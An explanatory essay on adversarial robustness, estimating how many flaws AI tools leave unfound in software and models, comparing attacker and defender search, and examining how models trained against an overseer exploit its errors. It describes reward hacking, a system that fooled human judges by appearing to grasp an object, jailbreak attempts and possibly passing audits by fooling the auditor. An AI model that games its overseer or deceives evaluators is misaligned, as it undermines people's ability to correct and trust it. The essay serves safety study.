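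So far, the supply of flaws shows no sign of running out. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer pancake (2026) describes fixing everything that an OpenAI tool found in the program radare2, then receiving reports of 372 more flaws from Anthropic's tool. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Cloudflare's CEO expects the discoveries to continue for years, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). None of this refutes Mozilla, because a thorough search of old code would produce a surge of discoveries before a decline.

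The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses to search the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In six months, a tool based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities. A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, found 37. Only 25% of the findings overlapped.

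Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. By the same reasoning, if independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ in common, the total is about

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If both tools found the same 16 flaws, they found 66 different flaws between them, an overlap of about a quarter. The estimated total number of flaws is then $45\times37/16\approx104$, which leaves 38 unfound. But Groß says that the comparison tends to underestimate overlap, and in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. With that much overlap, the formula would give only about three unfound flaws.

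Even the higher estimate may be too low, because the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both tools mostly find the same easy flaws, their findings will overlap a lot and the estimate will leave out the hard ones. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) also compares the search to fishing in a murky lake, where someone who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake or may just need a net.

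Finding a flaw doesn't remove it. Anthropic reports that progress now depends on how fast people can verify and repair what AI finds. The Firefox team spends 27% of its engineering effort repairing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Hendrix and Faler cite a series of outages at large organisations which suggest that rushed repairs are themselves breaking things.

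Mozilla's argument is much weaker for neural networks. It relies on people having designed Firefox in parts they can understand, and nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way. A programmer can often repair one faulty line without changing the rest of the program, whereas retraining changes numbers that the network uses for many purposes. It is also unclear what counts as one flaw in a network. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, a Go program still lost to the next ring. Either training had failed to remove a single flaw that all the rings exploited, or each ring exploited a separate flaw and nine rounds were too few to remove them all.

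### Failures that nobody recognises

Many software flaws are easy to recognise once found. The reports that pancake received included inputs that crashed the program, so one person could check them all. Dai's objection about judges applies to failures that give no such signal. In an example from Saxe, only doctors with US citizenship are supposed to see a hospital's records, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners. If the rule isn't written in the program, even a superintelligent reader of the code can't tell that this is a mistake.

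Like the hospital's mistake, a chatbot's harmful answer often takes judgement to recognise. This affects the defender more than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge helped attackers pick their most promising attempt. But when attackers had 25 attempts, the choice of judge made almost no difference, because one of the attempts would work whether or not the attacker could tell in advance which one. The defender can't use repeated attempts to avoid judging, because adversarial training needs a right answer for every input the search finds.

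### An equally capable defender

The defender's AI may be as good as the attacker's. Gemini 4 Argon found failures in itself that its developer could have found first. Kurakin and colleagues mention GPT-Red, a system that applies this idea by training an attacking model against a defending one to make the defender more robust.

How well searching for flaws and repairing them works depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and one search has a 60% chance of finding each. If the defender repairs everything it finds, five searches leave about one flaw. If the chance is only 1%, five searches leave about 95 flaws, and an attacker who makes a single search of the same quality has a 62% chance of finding at least one. The defender would need about 300 searches to reduce the attacker's chance to 5%.

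A defender with no advantage in ability can therefore win by searching far more than the attacker. A large developer may be able to do this, and it has the model before anyone else. But many attackers can search too, and they can share what they find. The calculation also assumes that every search has the same chance of finding a given flaw. If the attacker's AI is good at finding a kind of flaw that the defender's AI nearly always misses, as Dai feared, extra searches by the defender won't help much.

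The defender's advantage also fades after release, because attackers can switch to newer models while the deployed model stays the same until its developer updates it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

### Proofs and the example of cryptography

Certificates and the guarantee for learners that can abstain are proven to hold however intelligent the attacker is, even if it has unlimited computing power. Dai doubted that anyone could formally define a limited attacker, but these proofs don't need such a definition.

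Such proofs do make other assumptions, which a clever attacker can look for ways around. Saxe gives the example of a program that is provably safe to run on safe data and gets its data from trusted websites. If somebody hacks one of those websites, the data may no longer be safe, and the program can then do harm even though the theorem is still true. An attacker can also bypass the software by persuading people to hand over their passwords. Some proofs also assume that a mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and a more capable attacker might solve it.

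*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the history of cryptography offers some hope. For many decades, no cipher could withstand a serious attempt to break it. The Data Encryption Standard dates from 1975 and was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has received wide scrutiny, and experts still believe it is secure in practice. Learned systems could likewise become secure if there is a defence that is hard to discover but almost impossible to break afterwards.

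In March 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. This is much easier to achieve than a complete defence because it allows smaller failures, as long as attackers eventually run out of them. FAR.AI expected more progress after the transformation because far more money would depend on secure AI and AI could do some of the research, but it acknowledged that attackers would also benefit from both changes.

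### Overseers and the systems they train

The attacker may also be just a simple training process that can't reason about the defence. Finding a flaw doesn't always take intelligence. The program that beat KataGo, for example, loses to amateurs. A simple search can succeed if it gets many attempts and a score after each one.

Developers provide exactly these conditions when they use one model to train another. A common method first trains an overseer to predict how people would rate an answer. It then trains the main model to produce answers that the overseer rates highly. If an answer $y$ has true quality $r(y)$ and the overseer makes an error $e(y)$, the main model learns to maximise

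$$\hat r(y)=r(y)+e(y)$$

The main model can earn a higher score by improving its answer or by finding one that the overseer overrates. Training therefore unintentionally searches for the overseer's mistakes, and the overrated answers it finds are adversarial inputs to the overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that overseers for language models still give high scores to some gibberish. Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the main model for moving too far from its starting point.

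FAR.AI made a subjective estimate of this danger for several ways of using one AI system to help train or check another.

| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores answers, based on human ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge difficult answers | Medium | High | High |
| Answers questions as part of a group of copies that a new system imitates | High | Low | Medium |
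| Provides behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditor is safer than an overseer because the main system gets no reward for fooling the auditor. But a company whose expensive model fails one audit will probably change the training and try again rather than abandon it. Each new version might pass because it is better or because it happens to fool the auditor.

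One objection to FAR.AI's argument is that developers can keep correcting an overseer while it is in use. When the main model starts to exploit a mistake, people can label the bad answers correctly and retrain the overseer on them. The results on learning to abstain give this some theoretical support. They show that a learner that is told the right answers afterwards can limit its total mistakes even against an attacker, at least for simple enough rules.

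FAR.AI agrees that correction helps when people notice the problem in time. But the main model may find new mistakes faster than people can correct them, and overseers have kept overrating gibberish even though developers often retrain them repeatedly. People can also be wrong about the right answer. In one experiment, a system in training learned to fool the people judging it by appearing to grasp an object without doing so. Researchers have proposed ways to help human judges, such as having two AI systems debate an answer in front of them. These methods are meant to catch answers that would fool a person working alone, but they can't catch an answer that fools both the person and the AI helping them.
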